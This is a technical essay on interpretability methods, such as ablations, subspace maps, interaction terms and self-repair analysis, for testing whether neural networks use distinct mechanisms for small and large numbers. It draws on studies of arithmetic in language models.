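The same last-digit feature was active when the model had to complete the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The correct year was 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed only in its last digit, from 1995 to 1998.

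These features belong to an approximate copy of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model's own explanations can't replace this tracing. Its explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, but the traced pathways look nothing like that.

### Removing rough or exact information

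Swapping the feature changed the last digit without changing the size. A double dissociation also needs an intervention that changes the size but not the last digit. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) made both kinds of intervention on GPT-2-XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it to add two numbers of up to 260, and it got 99.7% of new sums right.

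Each layer's attention and MLP outputs raise or lower the scores of the possible answers from 0 to 520. Zhou and colleagues described these changes as a sum of waves. A wave with a period of 2 favours either even or odd numbers, and one with a period of 10 favours numbers with a particular last digit. A wave with a period of 520 has one broad peak near the correct answer. They removed either the slow waves, with periods longer than about 10, or the fast ones.

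| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The two filters also led to different mistakes. Without the MLPs' slow waves, the model gave the right last digit but missed by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without attention's fast waves, its errors were all smaller than 6.

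The measured damage depends on the scoring. If answers within 5 count as correct, removing attention's fast waves appears to do no harm, although it lowers exact accuracy by 21 points. If answers within 10% count as correct, no sum of 50 or more can be wrong, because 5 is at most 10% of those sums, so all the remaining errors fall on smaller sums. An experimenter could easily mistake this pattern for the loss of a mechanism for sums below 50.

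The split between attention and MLPs is incomplete. Removing the fast waves from both did far more damage than removing them from either one alone, so the MLPs evidently also supply some of the exact information. A network can also do fairly well without a separate exact part. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it developed no prominent fast waves, but it got 94.4% of sums right and was never off by more than 2.

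Rough and exact information may also share one representation. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a generalised helix, a curve that turns periodically as it advances. Ablating the whole helix would remove both kinds of information, so the network would appear to have a single mechanism. According to the paper's online summary, periodic features alone don't readily explain how a model tells which of two numbers is greater. A comparison task is therefore a useful check, because ablating only the part of the helix that carries exact information should hardly affect whether the model picks 47 or 82 as the greater number.

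### A code for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) found evidence of a finer division, by digit. Levy and Geva trained a probe for each digit of the numbers up to 2000, with the ten possible digits arranged in a circle. The probes recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B. A probe that used a single circle for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time in both models. Tokenization doesn't explain this, because the results were similar even though Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into digits and Llama's keeps any number up to 999 as one token.

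Llama's mistakes also fit a digit code. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When it picked the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was right 94% of the time if they differed in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. If Llama compared numbers on a single number line, it should find 121 and 171 much easier to tell apart than 121 and 122.

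To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved the activation to the opposite side of one of them. This should add 5 to the digit modulo 10, turning 375 into 325, for example. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. It therefore seems to use the digit code, but it may also encode the same numbers in other ways, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

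A digit code is particularly easy to mistake for a split by size, because the numbers 1 to 4 have no tens digit. Ablating the code for tens could ruin answers from 20 to 80 and spare answers from 1 to 4, while ablating the code for units would ruin the small answers and leave the large ones roughly right. The errors can distinguish a digit code from a split by size. Without the code for tens, a network shown 47 items might answer "27" or "87", whereas a network that had lost a mechanism for large numbers would get the 7 right only by chance.

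### Rules for particular ranges

A network can also divide numbers by size and by precision at the same time. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied problems such as 226 − 68 in four language models. In Llama 3 8B, about 1.5% of the neurons in each middle and late MLP were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property such as whether a number in the problem is even.

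For each rule, they set its neurons to zero and tested 100 problems where the rule applied and 100 where it did not. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems where the rule applied, and generally by less on the others. The network still solved many of the problems where the rule applied, partly because several rules contribute to each answer.

Ablating the neurons for results from 150 to 180 should therefore harm that range more than others. Like value-tuned units, such neurons could produce a double dissociation even if the network has no special border between small and large. These neurons give only a rough range for the result, while rules about odd and even numbers can apply to results of any size. If an ablation removes only a range rule, the wrong answers should still tend to have the right last digit. Nikankin and colleagues report accuracy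 for these ablations, which doesn't show whether the wrong answers keep the right last digit.

### Adding months in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition even for months, weekdays and hours. To work out which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. Copying the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tends to make the model answer "February". Copying the sum from the months question into an addition problem tends to produce "14", or sometimes "114".

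Much of this addition depends on 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* works through 6 + 8 as an example. On the circle with period 5, 6 and 8 become 1 and 3, which add up to 4. On the circle with period 10, 6 + 8 wraps around to 4.

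The circle of ten leaves 4, 14, 24 and so on as possible answers. The circle of 20 narrows these to 14, 34, 54 and so on, and the circle of 100 leaves only 14, 114, 214 and so on. This would explain why the model sometimes answers "114". It also suggests that precision comes in several steps, so a division into one rough part and one exact part may be too simple. The neurons that determine the last digit are in an MLP in Llama, but GPT-2-XL relies more on attention to determine it, so an experimenter has to locate the parts separately in each model.

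Two of the results could be mistaken for evidence of a split by size. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 neurons in that MLP and set the others to zero, accuracy on sums fell to 86%, mostly because of errors on problems with two large numbers. They suspect that their selection missed some neurons with long periods. Those neurons would belong to the same system as the 28, so the drop would not show a separate mechanism for large sums.

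The model answered every months question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those with larger sums. Copying activations from questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, into addition problems still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

### Crossing range with score

To tell the two kinds of split apart, the experimenter should score every answer twice, once for whether it is exactly right and once for whether it falls within a fixed distance of the true number, such as 5. That distance has to be the same number for both ranges, not a percentage. With a tolerance of 10%, the only acceptable answer for 3 objects is "3", so the two scores would be identical.

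Suppose a network has a rough part that estimates any quantity with a standard deviation of 2, and an exact part that supplies the last digit. The network answers with the number ending in that digit that is closest to the estimate. Without the exact part, it rounds the estimate, and without the rough part, it picks the tens digit at random. A second network has separate mechanisms for small and large quantities, each right 99% of the time. If it loses the mechanism it needs, it guesses a number from 1 to 99. The table compares the two networks' scores for 3 and 53 objects.

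| Split and ablated part | 3 objects, exact | 3 objects, within 5 | 53 objects, exact | 53 objects, within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By precision, none | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| By precision, exact part | 20% | 99% | 20% | 99% |
| By precision, rough part | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| By size, small-range mechanism | 1% | 8% | 99% | 99% |
| By size, large-range mechanism | 99% | 99% | 1% | 11% |

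In a split by size, an ablation lowers both scores for one range. In a split by precision, it affects both ranges equally, and ablating the exact part lowers only the exact scores. When an experimenter ablates S, a set of components that seems to serve small quantities, the most informative cell is exact accuracy on large quantities, which stays at 99% if S serves only small quantities and falls to 20% if S makes every answer exact.

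Using only one score per range can create a double dissociation. Suppose the experimenter allows only the answers 1 to 9 for small sets and accepts anything within 5 for large ones. Ablating the exact part then leaves accuracy at 20% for 3 objects and 99% for 53. Ablating the rough part leaves it at 100% for 3, where the last digit is the whole answer, and 10% for 53. This looks like strong evidence for a separate mechanism in each range, even though the network processes 3 and 53 in the same way.

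Establishing a split by precision requires ablating the rough part as well as the exact part. Ablating the exact part removes exact answers and leaves approximate ones, but a single estimator that became noisier would show the same pattern. Ablating the rough part produces answers of the wrong size with the right last digit, which noise would not do. The experimenter should therefore record how often the last digit is right. This score also helps to identify a digit code, since ablating the code for tens can give the same four scores as ablating a large-range mechanism.

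The test works only if the intact network often names large quantities exactly. If it gets 53 right only 20% of the time, ablating an exact part has little to remove, so it is better to use the lower end of the large range. One pattern would suggest a mixed case. If ablating S lowers only exact accuracy on small sets, and the network was exact on large ones to begin with, S is probably an extra step that makes small answers precise. (The experimenter should compare margins as well as percentages, for the reasons given in the section on ablation.)

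### From written numbers to counted items

These findings may not apply to counting, because a written number already contains its last digit. A model that reads "36" is given the 6, but a model shown 36 dots has to register every dot exactly once to find it, and a single missed dot changes the digit. The exact part would probably fail as the number of dots grew, while the rough part kept working. A split by precision could then produce a real border between exact small answers and approximate large ones.

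There is some evidence that models use the same code for numbers in different formats. Levy and Geva trained their probes on numerals, and the probes also worked on number words. Feucht and colleagues found neurons that mattered for months and weekdays as well as numerals. But the prompts in both studies state the quantities or name something with a fixed place in a sequence, so the model never has to count.

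The same is true of Hu and colleagues' sentences about sets, such as one about having three apples. In sentences about odd and even numbers, they found an angle of 88.8 degrees between the directions for size and for odd or even. An experimenter could therefore remove one direction with little effect on the other. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the angle is not evidence of a special arrangement.

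Some counting errors look as if the model got only one part of the number wrong. Most of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors past its limit were exactly 100 too low, and Qwen2.5-32B tends to give even numbers for lists of odd length. These errors could arise during counting or when the model turns the count into a numeral. The second explanation is plausible because Dai and Fan found a late subspace that carries the answer whether the model has counted or copied it.

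One could test this by identifying the last-digit neurons on addition problems and ablating them while the model counts lists of 3 and 25 items. If both answers become slightly wrong, counting uses these neurons at some point. One could then copy the model's representation of the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a run where it counts three apples, one layer at a time. If the answer changes to "14" only when the copied layer is among the last few, the two tasks probably share just the step that writes the number. If it already changes around layer 18, where Llama adds, the count itself probably uses the same representation.

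## Components that overlap or compensate for one another

The drop in accuracy after an ablation measures a component's contribution only if the experimenter can remove that component without changing anything else. This is not possible if two mechanisms use the same neurons, because removing one damages the other, and the two can then look like a single mechanism. It is also not possible if later components change their output to compensate for a missing earlier one. The drop in accuracy then reflects both the removal and the compensation, so an important component can look useless.

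### Shared neurons, separate subspaces

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, which store a small-range estimate s and a large-range estimate l like this:

neuron 1 = s + l

neuron 2 = s − l

For 3 objects, the small-quantity estimate s is 3 and the large-quantity estimate l is 0, so both neurons have the value 3. For 30 objects, s is 0 and l is 30, so the neurons have the values 30 and −30. Later layers recover s as half the sum of the two values and l as half the difference. Setting either neuron to zero reduces the estimates from 3 to 1.5 and from 30 to 15, so testing one neuron at a time suggests a single mechanism. But subtracting the two neurons' average from each removes s and leaves l intact. Replacing both values with their average removes l and leaves s intact, so the two estimates dissociate completely even though each neuron carries both.

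A network may also store more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. If the network uses more than 1,000 directions, some must overlap, and activity along one produces a little false activity along others. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) point out in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that neither superposition nor spreading a computation over many neurons settles whether a network is modular. Finding that most neurons respond to both small and large quantities therefore doesn't show how many mechanisms there are.

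### When the directions are not perpendicular

In the example, s and l are perpendicular. Suppose a small-range and a large-range direction, each of length 1, are 60 degrees apart instead. Experimenters usually remove the small-range direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. The large-range direction has a component of length 0.5 (the cosine of 60 degrees) along the small-range direction, so the subtraction removes that component too. A later layer that reads the large-range direction then gets 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 instead of 1, and the experimenter sees damage to large quantities that isn't caused by a shared mechanism.

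An oblique map avoids this. It expresses each activation as a certain amount of the small-range direction plus a certain amount of the large-range one, sets the small-range amount to zero and converts the result back. The price is distortion, which the condition number measures. This is the most that a map stretches any vector divided by the least that it stretches any vector. For two directions at an angle θ, it is

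κ = cot(θ / 2)

| Angle between the directions | Squared length lost with ordinary removal | Condition number of the oblique map | Growth of noise in the small-range amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 times |
| 60° | 25% | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| 30° | 75% | 3.7 | 2.0 times |
| 10° | 97% | 11.4 | 5.8 times |
| 1° | over 99.9% | 115 | 57 times |

When the small-range and large-range directions are 10 degrees apart, random variation in the activations becomes almost six times as large in the estimated small-range amount, so subtracting that amount adds a lot of noise to the network. No linear map can separate all the directions if there are more of them than neurons. For example, when two neurons hold three directions 120 degrees apart, removing one leaves the other two opposite each other, so equal activity along both cancels out.

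An unrestricted map can also appear to separate almost anything. If a layer has 4,000 neurons and the experimenter has recorded its activity on 500 inputs, some linear map will usually reproduce even arbitrary labels for those inputs. The experimenter therefore has to limit the map's condition number in advance and test the map on new inputs.

### Looking for subspaces that dissociate

Saha and colleagues learn a map Q from a layer's activations to new coordinates, which they divide into three blocks: one for task A, one for task B and a residual for everything else. They train Q so that a linear readout can perform each task from its own block. Then they run the network on new inputs. At every step, they set one block to zero, convert the coordinates back to activations and let the network continue.

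Q can be a permutation, an orthogonal map or an invertible map, in order of increasing freedom. A permutation can only reorder the neurons, so it succeeds only if different neurons serve the two tasks. An orthogonal map can rotate the space, which would be enough for the example with s and l. An invertible map can also skew the space, up to a maximum condition number. If a rotation works where a permutation fails, the tasks share neurons but have separate perpendicular subspaces.

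To score the result, they use a dissociation index:

D = max(0, min(a₁, a₂) − max(b₁, b₂))

where a₁ and a₂ are the losses in accuracy on the task each ablation targets, and b₁ and b₂ are the losses on the other task. For the invented result scored earlier, the index is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22.

The clearest results come from recurrent networks of 256 neurons that Saha and colleagues trained on 11 tasks. One task required the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another to report which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks whose neurons used the tanh function, which levels off at both ends, assigning individual neurons to these two tasks gave an index of 0.00, while a learned permutation gave 0.08, a rotation 0.37 and an oblique map 0.47. An experimenter who ablated only neurons would have concluded that these networks had no separate mechanisms for the two tasks.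 In networks that used softplus instead, assigning individual neurons already gave 0.59.

The pairs of tasks that did not dissociate are more relevant to small and large quantities. When one task was the same comparison as the other with a delay between the stimuli, the best index was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks, even with an oblique map. Naming 3 and naming 30 are more like this pair than like two unrelated tasks. The delayed task requires everything the immediate one does, plus memory, so the pair allows at most a single dissociation, for which the index is close to zero. A low index therefore can't show that the mechanisms are identical, and the experimenter should report all four losses as well.

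In another experiment, networks received noisy evidence about motion and color, and a signal indicated which one to report. Even with rotations, the index was near zero, but oblique maps separated the two decisions.

| Ablated block | Motion correct | Color correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

These averages give an index of 0.28. Guessing is right half the time on this task, so the index could not have exceeded about 0.37. Ablating the motion block removed nearly all of the network's ability to judge motion. Ablating the residual lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both tasks, so both decisions also depend on a shared part of the network.

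Saha and colleagues checked whether a flexible map could have produced the result. The average index was 0.261 for the properly fitted maps, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of distortion and 0.010 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. They also removed the single direction that best predicted the motion, and another for the color. Each direction explained about three quarters of the variance in the motion or color evidence, but accuracy fell by less than 0.5%, so a test that removed only one direction would have missed both mechanisms.

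The evidence from vision and language models is weaker because it rests largely on retrieval. Saha and colleagues learned a block for grammar and a block for meaning. They then checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in the grammar block shared its grammatical structure, and whether its nearest neighbours in the meaning block shared its meaning. In GPT-2 XL, an oblique map separated grammar from meaning well, while a permutation didn't separate them at all. Like a probe, retrieval doesn't show that the model uses the blocks this way, and Saha and colleagues describe behavioural tests as a natural next step. In the vision experiments, some of the maps had condition numbers around 10,000. If only two directions caused a condition number that high, they would be about a hundredth of a degree apart. However, Saha and colleagues report that the separation did not depend on such extreme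 maps.

### Applying the method to 3 and 30

To adapt this method, the experimenter records a layer's activations for both ranges and learns one block sufficient to name small quantities and another sufficient to name large ones. It makes sense to try a permutation first, then a rotation, then an oblique map with a condition number of at most 10, for example. The experimenter then ablates each block on held-out inputs and scores the network on both ranges.

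The training only requires each block to be sufficient, so both blocks may contain the same information. If the network stores one number line twice, each block could contain one copy. Ablating either block alone might then do little harm, so the experimenter would have to ablate both to see the effect. A learned block may also include directions that normally don't affect later layers, which is the problem behind the dispute over subspace patching.

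The experimenter can run a shuffled-label control by randomly reassigning the true quantities among the inputs within each range, learning a new map and repeating the ablations. If the index on held-out inputs is about as high as before, the map's flexibility explains the result. But a low index in this control doesn't rule out a single mechanism with value-tuned units, because the units for 3 and 30 lie in different subspaces. To check for this, the experimenter can relearn the map for other pairs of ranges with a gap of one doubling, such as 2 to 4 against 8 to 16 and 8 to 16 against 32 to 64. If the index is equally high for both pairs, the border between small and large isn't special.

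### Losses that do not add up

Compensation calls for ablating components together as well as separately. The interaction term compares the two:

interaction = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

The table shows four invented cases, with losses as a percentage of the intact margin between the right answer and its nearest competitor.

| Relation between A and B | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Interaction | Shapley values |
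|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each backs up the other | 5 | 5 | 60 | +50 | 30 and 30 |
| One path in series | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 | 20 and 20 |
| Independent contributions | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 20 and 20 |
| B opposes A in proportion to A's signal | 60 | −40 | 60 | +40 | 80 and −20 |

If components A and B back each other up, each can largely replace the other, so ablating only one has almost no effect. If they work in series, A passes its result to B, and removing either breaks the same path. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes these relations as logic gates: OR for components that can replace each other, AND for components that are both necessary, and ADDER for components whose contributions add up. In the GPT-2 circuit it examines, OR gates usually connect functions in nearby layers, so those layers may be a good place to look for backups.

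The Shapley value divides the joint loss between the components by averaging the loss that removing each one adds, over all the orders in which the experimenter could remove them. In the backup case, removing A adds a loss of 5 if it goes first and 60 − 5 = 55 if it goes second, an average of 30. In the series case, removing A adds 40 if it goes first and nothing if it goes second, an average of 20. Shapley values therefore reveal the importance of backups that look unimportant when removed alone. But they are 20 and 20 both in the series case and when the components contribute independently, so they can't replace the interaction term.

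Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every subset of components, which means about a million ablations for 20 components. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated the values from samples and found that removing the 30 highest-ranking filters practically destroyed an image classifier's accuracy. An experimenter comparing small and large quantities needs separate Shapley values for each range, since a component could matter a lot in one and not at all in the other.

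Margins are also a better measure than accuracy for interactions, because accuracy can make independent components look like backups for each other. Suppose the right answer leads by a margin of 3 and two independent components each contribute 2. Ablating either leaves a margin of 1, so the answer is still right. Ablating both makes the margin −1, so the answer is wrong. Accuracy falls by 0 points for each single ablation and 100 for the double ablation, which looks like a backup, but the margin falls by 2 for each and 4 for both, so the effects add up.

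Averages can also hide interactions. If two heads back each other up for half of the inputs and work in series for the other half, interactions of +50 and −50 average to zero. More generally, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that a single signed score mixes up unique contributions, redundancy and synergy (a joint effect that neither part has alone). Patching one component at a time does not avoid the problem. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), a component's measured effect includes its interactions with other components, which can hide the component or inflate its importance.

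### Self-repair

Later components in language models change their output after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described in *The Hydra Effect* how another attention layer can compensate for an ablated one, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could be expected to encourage backups. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair after ablating single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The repair varied a lot between prompts. It was usually incomplete, but sometimes it more than made up for what the ablation removed.

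Some of this compensation needs no backup component, because transformers also rescale the final activation vector, a step called LayerNorm. Suppose this vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. Rescaling the vector to length 1 gives the larger part a length of 0.8. If an ablation removes the smaller part, the larger part has length 1 after rescaling, which is 25% longer, although no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda also identified "anti-erasure" neurons, which normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less when the head is missing.

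*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-repair in GPT-2 small when the model names the recipient of a gift. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name. When the researchers ablated all three, the right name's margin over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects. If S behaved like these three heads, ablating it would reduce the margin by only 11%, and an experimenter might conclude that the network had no mechanism for small quantities.

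### Switching on or letting go

It is less clear whether such heads stay inactive until another component is removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most apparent self-repair comes from counterweights, which always respond to a component's signal in the opposite direction, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer.

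Instead of ablating these neurons completely, Ahmad and colleagues shifted their activation gradually from its value for a true statement to its value for the false version, or the reverse. A backup that switches on should do little at first and then respond suddenly, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion. The contributions followed the formula

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 when the main neuron has its normal value, −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. The number γ is the slope, and it is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted two others reasonably well, though Ahmad and colleagues note that other smooth curves might have done so too. They had also selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity,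 so the proportion of counterweights need not be the same in other settings.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small could be counterweights in this sense, since 0.57 and 1.68 may be two points on one line. But one explanation may not cover every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads one after another from Pythia-410M, a small language model, increased the response of backup heads and released heads that normally suppress copying. When only the direct input from the removed heads was missing, the suppressing heads still responded but the backup heads didn't. The backup heads therefore seem to react to something besides the loss of that direct input.

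In an ablation test, the most useful difference between a reserve component and an opposing one is the joint loss, the damage from ablating both A and B. If B is a reserve for A, the joint loss is larger than the loss from ablating A alone. If B only opposes A, as in the last row of the table above, the joint loss is no larger than the loss from A alone, and ablating B improves the answer. The interaction term is positive in both cases, so it can't distinguish them without the separate losses.

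The formula also shows how the choice of replacement value might make compensation differ between small and large quantities. Suppose a component's activation equals the number of items, and the experimenter replaces it with the average over both ranges, about 26. For 30 items, with 20 as the comparison, λ is 0.2. For 3 items, with 2 as the comparison, λ is 47, far outside the range from −1 to 1 for which Ahmad and colleagues tested the line. Later components may respond quite differently to the two replacements even if the network uses the same mechanism for both numbers. Replacing 30 with 20 and 3 with 2 instead makes λ −1 in both cases.

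### Finding the backups

Gong and colleagues look for backups by first ablating the known components. They then ablate each remaining head and compare the effect with that of ablating the same head in the intact network. Ablating a backup has little effect in the intact network but a large effect once the main components are gone. Given a randomly chosen known backup head and another random head, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact network. When Gong and colleagues instead began by ablating other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the method was not just responding to general disruption.

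The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied task. In 11 of 12 further tests, higher-ranked heads also tended to do more of the repair, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

In a test of small and large quantities, the experimenter would ablate S, search for heads whose effect on small sets has grown, and then ablate them together with S on held-out inputs. Alternatively, the experimenter could ablate only S and fix the other heads' activations at their values from the intact run, which prevents them from compensating. When Gong and colleagues fixed the eight known backups in this way, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Fixing the LayerNorm factors at their intact-run values removes another source of apparent repair. With these factors fixed, the known backups retained about 80% of the growth in their effect.

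If the search finds components of L, the interpretation changes. Suppose that for 3 objects, ablating S reduces the margin by 5%, ablating L has no effect, and ablating both reduces it by 60%. L is not necessary for small sets in the intact network, but it can take over when S is missing. Sternberg's criterion requires L to be irrelevant to small sets regardless of the state of S, so the test should always include ablating S and L together.

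### Searching for whole sets

Ablating every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small is feasible, because its 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs. But a backup may involve ten components, and the heads form about 770 trillion sets of ten. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) search for sets of components by giving each component a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the component keeps its own activation, at 1 it receives the activation from a changed input, and in between it receives a mixture. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers at once to maximize the effect, while a penalty pushes each number towards 0 or 1 and keeps the set small.

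Yan and colleagues tested this method on gender bias, for example by changing "she" to "he" in the input. In GPT-2 medium, they compared it with ranking attention heads by their individual effects and with a greedy search, which at each step adds the head that most increases the joint effect.

| Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranking | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 minutes |
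| Greedy search | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 minutes |
| Gradient search | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 minutes |

Quadrupling the number of heads improved the results of separate ranking only slightly, which suggests that the method kept adding heads whose effects overlapped. The gradient search nearly matched the greedy search in a fraction of the time, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best set. On Llama-3.2-1B, separate ranking did better than the gradient search on one of the two bias tests with 10% of the heads.

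Because the method maximizes a single score, an experimenter could use it to find the set of components whose ablation harms performance most on small quantities and least on large ones, then run it again with the ranges reversed. The experimenter should use held-out inputs and also run the same search on two arbitrary groups of quantities, each containing both small and large numbers, to see how much dissociation it finds by chance. It is also better to search heads and neurons separately, because when Yan and colleagues searched them together, the search selected almost only neurons, which were far more numerous and had a stronger combined effect.

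### Partly distinct, or not decidable

The mechanisms are "partly distinct" if each range has a part that the experimenter can remove without harming the other range, and both ranges also need a shared part. The networks that judged motion and color are an example, because their two blocks dissociated but ablating the residual impaired both decisions. A shared representation of quantity with two readouts would also qualify, as would an L that can compensate for a missing S, provided that each set also has some function that the other can't perform. The experimenter should then report the sizes of the separate and shared parts, since a network in which the shared part accounts for 5% of the margin is very different from one in which it accounts for 80%.

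In other cases, the rival answers predict the same result for every intervention the experimenter can make. Joshi and colleagues call such hypotheses an equivalence class and compare them to two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same and cannot be told apart until someone brings a magnet. The right verdict in these cases is "not decidable with these components". It applies if the ranges separate only with an extreme condition number, if shuffled labels produce an equally high index, or if no ablation affects either range until the ablated set is large enough to disrupt unrelated tasks too.

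This verdict depends on the level of analysis. For the tanh networks, it would have been correct after ablating single neurons, when the index was 0.00, but a rotation would have changed it. An experimenter who finds no dissociation between 3 and 30 can check whether the method separates two abilities that are more likely to differ, such as counting a list and making a verb agree with its subject. If it doesn't separate those either, its failure to separate 3 from 30 is no evidence of a single mechanism.
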